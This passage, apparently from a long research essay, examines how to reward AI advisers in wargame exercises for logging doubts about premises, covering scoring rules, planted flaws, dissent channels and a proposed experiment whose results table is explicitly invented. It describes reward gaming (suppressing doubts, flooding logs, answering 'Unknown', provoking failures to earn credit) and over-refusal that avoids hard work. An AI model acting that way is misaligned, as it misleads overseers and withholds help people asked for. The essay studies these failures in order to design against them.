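If the answer comes first, the adviser can't read the log while it writes the plan. The log can also refer to a recommendation that already exists, which makes it much easier to say what would change. But a model that has just written three pages about refuelling in the ally's port may defend that plan. The reward for the log discourages this, but the model may still express its doubts more weakly than it would have before writing the plan.

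If the log comes first, the adviser looks for flaws before it has a plan to defend. But it then writes the plan with its doubts in mind, and may add a tanker without saying so in case the ports stay shut. The sponsor asked what to do if the ports open, so the plan would answer a slightly different question. Putting the log first also reverses the incentive problem. If the log and plan share a single score, an adviser whose doubts make its plans worse can learn to stop recording them.

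Gu and colleagues' model caught more flawed questions but answered fewer sound ones when it judged each question before answering, which gives some idea of the size of these effects. The comparison isn't a clean test of order, partly because the model had to stop when it found a flaw, whereas an adviser writing a log has to carry on. Carrying on may not be difficult, since models in the cases that Geng and colleagues collected often named a flaw and then gave a verdict that ignored it. That was a failure in those cases, but it is close to what an adviser in an exercise has to do.

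Having the model write its answer before the challenge log seems the better default, mainly because it protects the part the sponsor asked for. Organisers who can spare the extra computing time could make two requests. They would ask for the answer alone, then give the same model the exercise and its finished answer and ask for the log. That way, the answer can't refer to a log that doesn't exist yet.

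### How people keep dissent on record

Human institutions also separate doing a job from recording a disagreement with it, and their experience bears on whether anyone would use a log.

In wargaming, records of this kind protect the analysis. Weuve and colleagues want designers to document a game's models so that controllers and analysts can understand the assumptions in them. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues, 2017) reports the advice of 17 experienced wargamers, who want organisers to state all assumptions at each milestone and in the final report. The group also recommends testing both implied and specified assumptions and having an independent board review them.

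Thomas Nagle, a retired US Army strategist, argues in War on the Rocks' *Conflicts in Wargames* that controllers should record players' disagreements that debate doesn't resolve. He also wants every game to have an objection phase, like the one in matrix games, where players argue about what their moves would achieve. People question claims more readily when the rules call for it, and a log heading that the adviser must fill in, even if only with "none", might encourage the adviser to do the same.

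This is advice about good practice, not evidence of how many controllers follow it. Nagle gives one example of a lesson learned despite a bad record. B. B. Bell, who commanded the American side in Millennium Challenge, learned from the sinking of his fleet and later set up more than 20 red teams in organisations he led. But Bell was there, and an officer with only the official analysis would have found it harder to learn the same thing.

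American intelligence estimates record dissent in the document. When the agencies can't agree, one of them can "take a footnote", which puts its view beside the majority's so that it isn't lost in a compromise. In the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, while the State Department's intelligence bureau wrote that the evidence did not make a compelling case. The bureau was right, and its dissent appeared in the estimate's key judgments, but the United States still invaded five months later. The public version of the estimate mentioned that some specialists doubted one piece of evidence, a purchase of aluminium tubes, but it didn't name the agencies or include the bureau's wider doubt.

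The U.S. State Department's Dissent Channel is the closest parallel to a separately scored log. It lets employees send disagreements about policy to the Secretary of State's planning staff. *Dissent Channel* (1998), a chapter of the department's staff manual, requires no clearance from the sender's superiors. The planning staff must acknowledge a message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60. Performance reports may not criticise employees for using the channel or for the views they express in it. So the department, like the organisers, tries to evaluate the work without counting the dissent against it. However, the channel only protects dissenters, whereas challenges in a log would also earn credit. Employees may also use the channel only for views they can't get across in the ordinary way, while an adviser would fill in its log every time.

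Employees rarely use the State Department's Dissent Channel. Berndt and Holzer, in *The State Department Dissent Channel*, count 404 messages in the department's retired files and an average of almost nine a year from 1972 to 2017, with a peak of 33 in 1977. The Congressional Research Service warns in *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* that the messages are hard to count because they are sensitive and classified. The reason for the low use is also unclear. When the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, interviewed officials for *Stifling Dissent* (2020), some blamed fear of retaliation, but others suggested that people may feel comfortable disagreeing in less formal ways.

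The fear has some basis. POGO describes a labour officer in Australia, Arthur Purcell, whose messages annoyed his ambassador. In 1978 a board found that the ambassador had retaliated against him and removed several poor ratings from his file, but by then he had been pushed into retirement. In 1994 the ambassador to Ireland punished two subordinates for using the channel. She received a formal reprimand but kept her job. Organisers of exercises can use software to keep the log from the judge every time, whereas an ambassador can't forget who sent a cable.

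The channel's most famous message also shows that a dissenter may lack important information. In 1971 staff at the American consulate in Dhaka, then in East Pakistan, protested at Washington's silence about mass killings by the Pakistani army. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2017), the consul general, Archer Blood, didn't know that Henry Kissinger was using Pakistan as a go-between for a secret opening to China. Blood therefore couldn't address one of the main reasons for the policy, though that doesn't make the protest wrong. An adviser that hasn't been told why a sponsor fixed a premise is in a similar position. It can usefully record its doubt, and someone who knows the reason can decide what to do about it.

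### If nobody reads the log

Decision makers are busy and asked for the answer, so they may well read the convoy plan and skip the log. If they do, the scheme would record mistakes without preventing them.

The history of the Dissent Channel gives this objection considerable support. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2011) concluded that the channel had done little to affect foreign policy in 40 years, and suggested that it had succeeded mainly in quelling dissent inside the department. A log could have the same effect if a sponsor answered every critic by saying that the doubts were on file. POGO found that replies often don't engage with the merits of a message. One diplomat, Joseph Cassidy, challenged the embassy's political strategy in Iraq and heard informally, long afterwards, that his memo had merit but not enough to change the strategy. Later, staff won an award for a message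 opposing the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development. One of them told The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that the Secretary of State had publicly denied that the message existed.

There is some evidence that messages do have an effect. Berndt and Holzer say that they have prompted policy reviews and changed timetables. Both worked for the department, and Holzer used to oversee the channel, so they are hardly neutral. The recent messages that might prove their point are still classified. But POGO, which is much more critical, describes a 2013 message about overlapping responsibilities for Afghanistan and Pakistan that led the department to reassess how it handled the region.

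Requiring an organization to resolve objections seems to work better than only requiring it to receive them. At the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a panel normally examines an employee's formal objection, and a senior official has to settle the matter. One panel member is drawn from a list that the employee can supply. POGO judges such procedures much more likely to produce identifiable changes. However, most of the commission's cases between 2005 and 2013 took 200 to 300 days, against a target of 120. From 2010 to 2018, employees used the panels a little over three times a year, and used a separate procedure for decisions that aren't yet final almost 15 times a year. That procedure may be used more because it is less work for everyone, but an objection is also more useful while people can still change the plan.

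Organisers could adopt the duty to respond without the panels. Before the report leaves the exercise, a controller would mark each material entry as accepted, rejected or not checked. Staff would then print the result beside the recommendation, for example "Depends on the ally's ports opening; adviser's doubt 60 per cent; not checked." They would have to add this after the judge has scored the answer, so that it can't affect the score. A sponsor could still ignore the warning, but anyone copying the plan into a briefing would have to keep it or deliberately delete it.

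Ignoring the log would also damage an AI adviser's habits less than a diplomat's. People stop writing when they get empty replies, but an AI adviser's habits come from its training rewards. If those rewards depend only on the quality of the log, the adviser will keep reporting doubts to a sponsor who never reads them.

### When an in-premise answer would do harm

Some premises are so wrong that even a well-labelled answer could be dangerous. Suppose the convoy exercise includes real ships, whose captains will follow the adviser's route that night. The scenario gives the depth of a channel as 12 metres, but the supplied chart gives 6. Logging the discrepancy at the end of a full sailing plan isn't enough, because a captain may act on the plan before anyone reads the entry.

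For cases like this the adviser needs a stop rule, which lets it withhold the answer and send only the challenge. The rule has to be narrow, or it will become the old escape under a new name. Let f be the probability that the premise is false, u the probability that someone acts on the answer before checking the premise, H the harm if they do, and d the cost of a delay. Stopping is worthwhile when

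f × u × H > d.

In an ordinary tabletop exercise u is close to zero, so the adviser should almost never stop, even if the premise is absurd. If f is 0.6, u is one in ten thousand, and a grounding would do a thousand times as much harm as a delay, the left side is only 0.06 times the harm of the delay. If real ships are waiting for orders, u might be one in ten, and the left side rises to 60 times that harm. The adviser can't work out u from the scenario, so the instructions should specify whether anyone outside the exercise could act on its output. They should also require specific evidence, such as the two conflicting depths, because an adviser that is vaguely suspicious of everything could otherwise choose any value for f.

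A stop should also be short. The adviser sends its entry to a named controller, who either corrects the premise or confirms that it is stipulated and that nobody will act on the answer. Either way, the adviser must then answer. This resembles Downes-Martin's advice to stop the game and call in the sponsor when a player insists on a change. Similarly, POGO notes that government employees must still obey lawful orders they disagree with, and Berndt and Holzer's article says that some dissenters carried out policies they had fought against, while others resigned when they could not do so.

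Stopping an exercise only delays the answer, so the adviser can't use a stop to avoid a hard exercise. The judge scores the delayed answer like any other and gives the challenge the same score it would have received in the log. If stops earned a bonus, the adviser would learn to report emergencies that didn't exist. If unnecessary stops carried a heavy penalty, it would learn to send the ships into the channel and mention the depth in the log instead of stopping. Organisers should therefore probably accept a few needless interruptions in exercises where real people will act on the answer.

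## Which logged challenges should earn credit, and how much?

A judge can score a logged challenge with confidence only if someone knows whether the challenged premise is false. Someone does know this for planted flaws, but for most other premises organisers have to give credit on weaker grounds.

### Planted flaws and sound twins

To plant a flaw in the convoy exercise, a designer can keep the port premise the same and change the evidence around it. In the sound version, the country brief says that the ally's government can open its ports by decree. In the flawed version, it says that parliament has to approve the opening and is in recess for another week. The two versions are otherwise identical, and an adviser that simply distrusts allies will challenge the premise in both.

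The designer decides what the ally would do, so the answer key depends on the designer's judgment. An expert might dispute that judgment, for example by objecting that a government can recall parliament overnight. The brief therefore has to make the flaw clear enough for competent judges to agree on it. This rules out some of the subtler flaws that organisers would most like an adviser to notice.

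*RPCBench* paired its requests in this way. When a model caught the flaw, it left the sound version unchallenged in more than 99 per cent of cases. Organisers could also score logs in pairs, giving credit only when the adviser challenges the flawed version and not the sound one.

If designers rewrite a sentence only in the flawed version, the adviser may learn to find the flaw by spotting the rewritten sentence. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas, guards against this by pairing each subtle corruption with a sham edit in the same style. For the convoy, the designer would also reword the twin's brief without changing its meaning.

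The sound premises also have to resemble the flawed ones. *Fallacy Benchmarks Measure Scheme Recognition, Not Fallacy Detection* (2026) examined four collections of good and bad arguments. At most a few per cent of the good arguments were of the same type as the bad ones, and classifiers had learned to recognise an argument's type rather than whether it was sound. If every planted flaw concerned an ally and every sound premise concerned fuel or weather, an adviser could get a perfect score by disputing every premise about an ally. The twin prevents this because it contains a sound premise about the same ally.

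*Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists* (2026) gives some evidence that this kind of training can work outside mathematics. Its models had to judge whether evidence was sufficient for a claim. When pressed to act and not asked to evaluate the claim, the trained model resisted flawed claims in all 40 ratings and named the specific defect, such as a confounding factor or people who hadn't answered a survey. A placebo model trained on broken pairings resisted in 5 per cent of ratings. The trained model wrongly refused 1.1 per cent of 281 well-formed claims and the placebo refused 91.1 per cent, so organisers who mislabel their twins could train advisers to reject sound claims. However, only five of the well-formed claims were held out of training, so memorisation could explain part of the result.

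### Scoring a stated probability

Each log entry states how likely the premise is to be false. The Brier rule, which Glenn Brier proposed for forecasts in 1950, scores such a number by its squared error. Let q be the stated probability, and let y be 1 if the premise is false and 0 if it is sound. The reward is

1 − (q − y)².

Suppose the adviser believes that the port premise is 70 per cent likely to be false. If it reports 0.7, it earns 0.91 when the premise is false and 0.51 when it is sound, which averages 0.79. If it claims to be certain, it earns 1 or 0, which averages 0.70. In general, an adviser with belief r that reports q expects

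1 − r(1 − r) − (q − r)².

Only the last term depends on the report, so the adviser does best by reporting what it believes. Statisticians call such a rule "proper".

Every honest entry earns at least 0.75 points on average, and the easiest entries earn the most. Giving a 0 per cent chance that "the island has a harbour" is false earns a full point, while an honest 60 per cent on the ports averages 0.76. An adviser scored on the sum of its entries will therefore fill the log with dozens of obvious truths, and the staff will have to find the ports among them. Averaging the scores instead rewards the adviser for listing the harbour and leaving out the ports.

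### Subtracting the base rate

Organisers can remove most of this incentive by subtracting the score of a forecaster who knows only how often premises are false. If one premise in five is false in the training exercises, that forecaster says 0.2 every time. The entry then earns

(0.2 − y)² − (q − y)²,

which averages (r − 0.2)² when the adviser is honest. The subtracted part doesn't depend on the report, so honesty is still the best policy. The table compares the two rules for four premises.

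| Premise | Honest probability that it is false | Plain Brier reward | Reward after subtracting the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The island has a harbour | 0% | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| The weather will stay calm | 20% | 0.84 | 0 |
| The ally will open its ports | 60% | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| The prime minister's name is as printed | 100% | 1.00 | 0.64 |

An adviser that knows nothing special about the weather now earns nothing by mentioning it. The harbour entry still earns 0.04, because being sure that a premise is sound is also informative. Sixteen such entries would earn as much as one flaw correctly reported with certainty, so flooding the log would still be worthwhile. The simplest fix is to ignore any report at or below the base rate. An adviser that puts the chance of a flaw below 0.2 would then lose points on average by inflating its report above the base rate.

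An adviser can still accumulate credit by logging many small doubts. A hundred entries with an honest probability of 25 per cent would together earn 0.25, as much as one entry at 70 per cent, but staff would have a hundred times as much to read. Deducting 0.01 per entry would make the adviser leave out anything below 30 per cent. Organisers can set the deduction according to how much they want to limit the reading.

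If designers write one sound variant for every flawed exercise, the port premise is false half the time. An adviser that has noticed this can earn 0.09 by reporting 0.5 without opening the country brief. Writing four sound variants for each flawed exercise would bring the base rate of false premises back down to a fifth.

The adviser's reported probabilities also depend on how often premises were false in its training. If one premise in five was false there and only one in twenty is false in real exercises, a reported 60 per cent corresponds to about 24 per cent. The staff can correct for this with Bayes' rule, but only if they have some idea of the real rate.

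### The adviser picks its own questions

Even after the base rate is subtracted, the adviser can still choose which premises to list, and it will favour the ones that score best. Flagging a misprinted name earns four times as much as giving an honest estimate of 60 per cent on the ports. The adviser can also split one doubt into several entries, disputing separately that the ports will open, that they will open within two days, and that the convoy can refuel there on the third day. The judge should give credit only once for each planted flaw, however many entries mention it.

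Models learn to choose questions that suit the scoring. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions and state their confidence. When the reward was the Brier score alone, accuracy fell almost to zero on all four datasets. A model can get the best possible Brier score by answering "Unknown" with confidence 0, because the answer is wrong and the stated confidence correctly gives it no chance of being right.

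Another rule tested gave 1 for a correct answer and subtracted twice the squared error in the confidence. Under this rule, a model with chance p of being right has an expected score of p(2p − 1) if it attempts an answer and reports its confidence honestly. That score is negative when p is below a half, whereas "Unknown" with confidence 0 earns 0. On questions about a set of documents, some of them missing, a model trained with this rule got 53 per cent of the easy questions and 10 per cent of the hard ones right, compared with 63 and 21 per cent for a model trained only on correctness. The rule did no visible harm on one mathematics dataset but drove accuracy to almost zero on another, so the theory shows when answering "Unknown" would score better, but not whether a model will learn to do it in training. Subtracting the squared error only once removes the incentive to answer "Unknown", and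 accuracy then stayed close to that of the correctness-only model.

Organisers could take the choice away by numbering the premises and requiring a probability for each one. This works well for planted flaws. It also solves the reading problem, because staff need to see only the entries with the highest doubts. But organisers can't number premises that nobody has noticed, such as the outdated night-effectiveness figure inside Rubel's simulation. They would still need an open section of the log for those, along with the fee.

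### Rewarding calibration and error detection

There is fairly good evidence that models can learn to state honest probabilities. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a reward that gave 1 point for a correct answer and, for every answer, subtracted the squared error in the model's stated confidence. Tan and colleagues found this version of the reward safe. For many questions, the researchers had removed one or both of the relevant passages from the accompanying documents. The average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers was 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained on correctness alone. Accuracy was 62.1 per cent, compared with 63.0 per cent.

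On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the gap was 0.21, much smaller than the 0.46 after ordinary training or the 0.40 before any training. It is still large enough that staff should be cautious about taking "60 per cent" literally in the first exercises of a new kind.

A small calibration gap doesn't mean the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. If one premise in five was false, an adviser that gave every premise a 20 per cent chance of being false would have no gap, but its log would be useless. Given one right and one wrong answer to the kind of question it was trained on, Damani and colleagues' model gave the right one higher confidence about 69 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The base-rate correction helps because it gives no credit for calibrated confidence that doesn't separate true premises from false ones.

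These models rated their own answers, whereas an adviser has to find fault with statements that someone else supplied. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) came closer to the adviser's task in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*. They trained a model to judge each sentence in answers to search-engine queries, first for whether it matched the supporting documents and then for whether it was true. The two judgments can differ. In one example, a document correctly gives 1949 as the year the novel *1984* was published, but the answer gives 1949 as the year Orwell wrote it. He had written it in 1948.

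About 87 per cent of the sentences were correct, so a model could do well by calling everything correct. The researchers first trained the model on worked examples, then compared three rewards in further reinforcement learning. The first gave credit only for correct verdicts on whether a sentence was true. The second added half as much credit for correct verdicts on whether the sentence matched the documents. The third also gave a bonus for flagging a false sentence and a penalty for missing one. Only the model trained with the third reward consistently beat the model trained on worked examples alone. The other two got worse at finding false sentences as training went on.

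The F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the false sentences and raises few false alarms, barely rose, from 0.338 to 0.345. Flagging every sentence in the test set would have scored about 0.22. The bonus did almost no harm to performance on correct sentences, so it seems worth having, but a model with these scores would still miss many flaws or dispute many sound premises.

Even so, a weak detector may be good enough to train with. Ma and colleagues used theirs, together with a model that rated usefulness, to reward another model's answers. On 100 test questions from a public dataset, the number of fully correct answers rose from 66 to 86. With the usefulness rating alone, it rose to 76. GPT-4.1 graded the answers, so the gain partly reflects one AI model's grading of another.

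An adviser that states probabilities shouldn't need the same bonus, because under the base-rate correction it earns nothing if it accepts every premise and writes "none" in every log. The rarity of challenges can still slow its learning, as it does in other reinforcement learning.

### How much a flaw matters

The scores so far treat the prime minister's name and the ports alike. To correct this, organisers need a measure of materiality, which can be defined as

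the probability that the premise is false × the gain from switching plans if it is.

Suppose the organisers value the outcomes of the convoy decision on a scale where higher is better:

| | Ports open | Ports stay shut |
|---|---|---|
| Send the convoy now | 90 | 10 |
| Hold it until a tanker can sail | 50 | 50 |

The in-premise answer is to send the convoy. If the ports stay shut, holding it is better by 40 points, so a 60 per cent doubt has a materiality of 0.6 × 40 = 24. That is also the average number of points the staff would gain by finding out the truth before the ships sail, rather than following the plan regardless. If spending an hour reading the ally's constitution would lose them fewer than 24 points, they should do it. The misprinted name has a materiality of zero, however certain the adviser is that it is wrong.

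Nobody can observe most of these inputs. The organisers see the adviser's stated probability, not the real one. The ports stay open in the exercise, so it produces no results for the shut-ports column, and even a real quarantine would show the result of only one choice. Controllers could replay the exercise with the ports shut and try both plans, but they would learn only how their own umpires value the results.

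For planted flaws, a panel can agree on the gain before the adviser sees the exercise. The judge then multiplies the entry's score by that gain. If 100 points count as 1, the port entry has a weight of 0.4 and earns 0.4 × 0.16 = 0.064 on average, while the name entry earns nothing. A fixed weight doesn't change which probability is best to report. The adviser shouldn't supply the weight, because it would learn to predict disaster in every entry. The weight also shouldn't depend on the adviser's own plan, because a fragile plan would raise it. The panel can use its own plan instead.

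The Brier rule works awkwardly when the stakes are very unequal. Suppose the scenario says that the strait is clear of mines and the adviser puts the chance of mines at 5 per cent. If there are mines, sending the convoy is worth −500, so switching gains 550 points and the materiality is 27.5, more than that of the ports. But a base rate of 20 per cent would exclude the entry. Even with a separate base rate of 1 per cent for mines, the weighted score would be only 5.5 × 0.04² ≈ 0.009, because under the rule a rise from 1 to 5 per cent earns the same credit as a rise from 41 to 45.

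A logarithmic rule would handle this better. If b is the base rate, it gives ln(q/b) when the premise is false and ln((1 − q)/(1 − b)) when it is sound. Honest reporting again earns the highest expected score, and the mines now earn about 0.23 after weighting, compared with 0.15 for the ports. However, a report of zero on a premise that proves false loses an infinite number of points. Limiting reports to between about 0.5 and 99.5 per cent, the range that Tan and colleagues suggest for a similar rule, would cap the loss. They also prove that a family of rules rewards honesty, each weighting levels of doubt differently, so organisers could choose one that gives most weight to the level at which their staff would act.

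### Rubrics and called-off bets

When nobody planted the premise, the judge usually has no known answer to compare a challenge with, but a rubric can still reward entries that would help someone check the premise. The judge might ask whether the entry quotes a particular premise, gives a reason specific to it, cites evidence that is in the brief, and names a practical check.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested AI models as overseers of recommendations. An overseer that rejected a bad recommendation scored a "right-reason hit" only if it named the criterion that the recommendation violated. Organisers can apply the same rule to planted flaws, so that an entry that disputes the ports because of the weather earns no credit. The researchers also sorted 934 reasons for rejecting good recommendations. In one category, overseers rejected an option because nothing positively confirmed that it met a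 criterion. "The brief doesn't confirm that the ports will open" is the same kind of complaint, and it fits nearly any assumption about an actor, so it shouldn't earn credit either.

Scoring with a rubric relies on the assumption that well-supported entries are more often right. This is plausible when the support comes from the brief, but the brief can be wrong, and as Ma and colleagues note, matching a document is different from being true. The rubric also doesn't distinguish an honest estimate of 60 per cent from an exaggerated 95 per cent if both entries cite the parliamentary recess. Organisers would be wise to keep rubric credit small compared with the credit for correct entries on planted flaws, or the adviser will learn to work on its prose more than its judgment.

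Sometimes a related fact will come to light later. The adviser can then make a called-off bet, which takes effect only if a stated condition is met. Otherwise, everyone gets their stake back. The adviser could write, "If the staff ask the embassy, there is an 80 per cent chance it will say that opening the ports requires a vote." The judge scores this forecast only if they ask. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer similarly use shares that pay out only if the decision maker observes a particular piece of evidence.

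Under this scheme, an adviser does best by reporting honestly if it can't influence whether the condition is met. Suppose the staff check only doubts above 50 per cent. An adviser with an honest doubt of 45 per cent earns nothing by reporting it, but can expect to earn about 0.06 by reporting 51 per cent and triggering the check. The staff should therefore choose which entries to check at random. This turns the called-off bet into what *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) calls spot-checking, where people's rewards depend on how their answers to a small share of the questions compare with the truth. If the staff check one entry in ten, multiplying the scores by ten keeps the average reward the same but makes the training signal noisier.

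Some conditional bets will almost never be settled, such as a bet on what the ally would do in a real quarantine, because their conditions are so unlikely to be met. Meeting the condition can also be evidence about the outcome. A government that sends a convoy has probably already secured a promise about the ports, so "if the convoy sails, the ports will open" may be a safe bet even though sailing without a promise would be reckless.

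### When advice changes what anyone sees

If staff act on the adviser's recommendation, they see only what follows from that choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that ordinary scoring can then reward the worse recommendation. Suppose sending the convoy is the better choice but could end in four equally likely ways, while holding it has one certain and rather poor result. Under their version of the Brier rule, an honest forecast scores 0.25 on average if the convoy is sent and 1 if it is held. An adviser scored on the accuracy of its forecasts will therefore recommend holding the convoy, because it can predict that result with certainty.

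They prove that a scoring rule of this kind that keeps the adviser's recommendation honest can strictly reward an accurate estimate of how good the result will be on average, but not accurate probabilities for particular outcomes, such as whether the ally opens its ports. The rules that work amount to giving or selling the adviser shares in the project, so that it gains when the project goes well. This assumes that the organisers can put a number on the result, which is hard for a company and harder for a quarantine.

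In their analysis of several experts, they warn that no expert should be able to profit when the project goes badly. A log that credits challenges to false premises comes close to allowing this, because plans often fail when their premises are false. An adviser could recommend sending armed escorts into the ally's harbour, alarm the ally into closing it, and then earn credit for having doubted that it would open. Planted flaws avoid this problem because the answer key is fixed before the adviser writes anything. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) lists outcomes fixed before the decision among the known remedies.

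Another remedy is for the staff to choose between options partly at random. Chen, Kash and Ruberry find that strictly rewarding honest forecasts about every option requires giving every option some chance of being chosen. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) explains the matching scoring rule, which divides each score by the probability of the action taken. If the staff follow the recommendation nine times in ten, the score for a forecast about the other option is multiplied by ten when they try it. Nobody would choose this way with real ships, but it is easy in an exercise. The controllers still open the ports every time, though, whichever option the staff choose.

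Competition between advisers removes the need for chance. In *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), two advisers make forecasts for each option, and one's gain is the other's loss. An adviser then gains nothing by steering the staff towards a predictable option, because its rival can predict that option just as well. With three or more advisers, this guarantee holds only if no group of them can gain by acting together. An adviser might also favour some decisions regardless of its score, perhaps because its training rewarded cautious plans. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) develops scoring rules for experts with a stake in the outcome, but organisers would need a good estimate of that stake.

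### Scoring advisers against each other

Peer prediction does without the truth altogether and scores each adviser by how well its log helps to predict another's. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a third model, which they call the expert, to make the predictions. If A and B are the two logs, A earns

log P(B given A) − log P(B),

where both probabilities come from the expert. Suppose the expert gives a 10 per cent chance that the second adviser will mention the parliamentary recess, and 40 per cent after reading the first adviser's log. The first adviser earns log 4, or about 1.4. "This is unrealistic" earns little, because if every adviser writes it the expert already expects it.

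Qiu and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it on pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the expert model used in peer prediction had only 135 million parameters. Peer prediction also worked better than using a 7-billion-parameter model as an ordinary judge. The same training hardly changed models that were already honest, so it may be more useful for correcting a deceptive adviser than for improving an honest one.

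The method assumes that the advisers and the expert share the same background beliefs, or that there are many advisers and experts with varied beliefs. Honest answering is then an equilibrium and scores higher than any other equilibrium, but the main theorems don't cover advisers that collude. The test questions also had correct answers, which gave honest models something to agree on. Advisers built from one model might agree about the ports because they learned from the same sources or share the same blind spot.

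A lone dissenter could score badly. The State Department's intelligence bureau was right about Iraq's nuclear programme in 2002, but its footnote would probably have done little to help anyone predict what the other agencies wrote. But Qiu and colleagues point out that a well-informed participant can sometimes help to predict other people's mistakes. An entry explaining why most planners would overlook the recess might earn credit that way.

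Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, score each forecast against one from someone with more information. For the port entry, this might be a specialist on the ally who has read every adviser's log. Because the specialist's view stands in for the truth, the adviser learns to predict that view, including any prejudices in it. The survey *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes this method as more a sequence of peer predictions than a market. It expresses scepticism about ordinary markets that settle at their own final price, because nothing outside such a market ties the price to the facts.

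Staff who can check even a few premises may not need peer prediction. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) compared plain spot checks with schemes that combine them with peer prediction. Under fairly natural conditions, the plain checks needed no more access to the truth than the combined schemes, and sometimes less. So checking a tenth of the entries about fleet sizes or parliamentary rules is probably a better use of time than building a panel of advisers to score one another.

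Spot checks influence the unchecked entries only if the adviser can't tell which entries the staff will check. It can easily tell that nobody will check an entry about what a foreign government would have done in a crisis that never happened. For such entries, the organisers have to hope that the adviser keeps the habits it learned on planted flaws.

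## How could one test what an adviser has learned?

The direct way to compare the scoring schemes is to train an adviser under each one and test them all on exercises they haven't seen. A short search in October 2026 found no published experiment that does this. *Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) trains a model to play Freeciv, a turn-based game of empire building, but the training objective is the final game score and the game has no premises meant to be disputed. The *Judge Before Answer* experiment by Li and colleagues rewarded models for recognising false premises, but in questions about photographs. *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)* (2026) describes a model trained on transcripts of 2,847 wargames from the US Army, NATO and elsewhere. That claim needs independent confirmation, and a model that learns to continue transcripts will mostly treat premises as the recorded players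 did.

### Four copies of one model

The missing experiment would start with a single model. The researchers would first train it on worked examples until it sometimes challenged a premise, so that there were challenges to reward. They would then train copies of it under four schemes:

| Scheme | What earns reward |
|---|---|
| Acceptance | A good in-premise answer, whether or not the premises are flawed |
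| Rejection | A good answer, or a fixed credit of 0.5 for any challenge |
| One graded score | A good answer to a sound exercise, or a warranted challenge to a flawed one |
| Separate log | The answer and the log, each with its own judge and its own reward |

Everything except the scoring scheme should stay the same, including the exercises, the share that are flawed and the amount of training. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* is a good precedent because its reinforcement learning runs all used the same number of sound problems and the same computing budget. Several runs per scheme would show how much of any difference is due to chance, and a copy with no reinforcement learning would show where the others started.

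If only one copy of the adviser has ever filled in a challenge log, a test that uses the log will partly measure practice with the form. The worked examples should therefore include both free text and logs, and every copy should take every test exercise once in each format. An adviser that reports flaws accurately in the log, where it is asked for them, but doesn't volunteer them in free text can still spot them.

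The test would pair each exercise that has a planted flaw with a sound version, and vary difficulty separately. The convoy exercise would have four versions, because the port premise can be sound or flawed and hostile submarines can be present or absent. If the flawed exercises were also the harder ones, nobody could tell whether an adviser had learned to notice flaws or to avoid hard questions. Before training, the researchers can measure difficulty by having the starting model answer the sound version repeatedly and recording the share of answers that judges approve.

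The researchers need about 200 exercises in each condition to have an 80 per cent chance of telling a false alarm rate of 10 per cent from one of 20 per cent, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* used 110 questions with false premises, which put its model's 69 per cent rate of invented answers somewhere between 60 and 77 per cent, precise enough to detect only large differences. Good scenarios also take a long time to prepare. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, a test of military planning, spent three to five hours checking and annotating each of their 136 scenarios. At that rate 200 exercises would take 600 to 1,000 hours, not counting the time needed to write the other three versions of each.

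### Deference, escape and discrimination

The researchers would report three results for each copy, separately for easy and hard exercises. The first is the share of flawed exercises in which the adviser names the planted flaw and gives a reason that bears on it. The second is the share of sound twins in which it raises a false alarm. The third is the quality of the in-premise answer, scored from 0 to 1 by a judge who sees nothing else, with 0 for a missing answer. If an adviser doesn't answer, the researchers should ask again, insist on an answer, and report that score separately. This would show whether the adviser can't plan the convoy or has only learned to avoid planning it.

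A test should count refusals separately from challenges to a premise, because a model can refuse a scenario for reasons unrelated to whether its premise is sound. In *WARBENCH*, GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18.4 per cent of the scenarios. The commercial models refused every scenario linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict and none set in post-Soviet Eurasia, although the violence was comparable.

It also helps to separate how well an adviser tells flawed premises from sound ones and how willing it is to object. A standard measure from signal detection theory does this:

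d′ = z(warranted challenge rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z(x) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share x of the curve below it. An adviser that challenges flawed and sound premises equally often has a d′ of 0, however often it objects.

The figures in this table are invented. They show roughly what one would expect from the arguments about each scheme, with answer quality measured on the sound exercises.

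| Scheme (invented results) | Difficulty | Warranted challenges | False alarms | d′ | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Easy | 4% | 1% | 0.6 | 0.82 |
| Acceptance | Hard | 5% | 2% | 0.4 | 0.41 |
| Rejection | Easy | 22% | 17% | 0.2 | 0.66 |
| Rejection | Hard | 81% | 77% | 0.1 | 0.09 |
| One graded score | Easy | 48% | 6% | 1.5 | 0.76 |
| One graded score | Hard | 74% | 23% | 1.4 | 0.29 |
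| Separate log | Easy | 68% | 8% | 1.9 | 0.81 |
| Separate log | Hard | 66% | 9% | 1.8 | 0.40 |

The acceptance copy shows deference, answering well but hardly ever objecting, whether or not the premise is flawed. Its d′ is unreliable because it is based on only about ten challenges in 200 exercises.

The rejection copy shows escape. In hard exercises, it disputes 77 per cent of the sound premises and rarely gives an answer. It also catches 81 per cent of the flaws in those exercises, the highest figure in the column, so it would look best if that column were the only one published.

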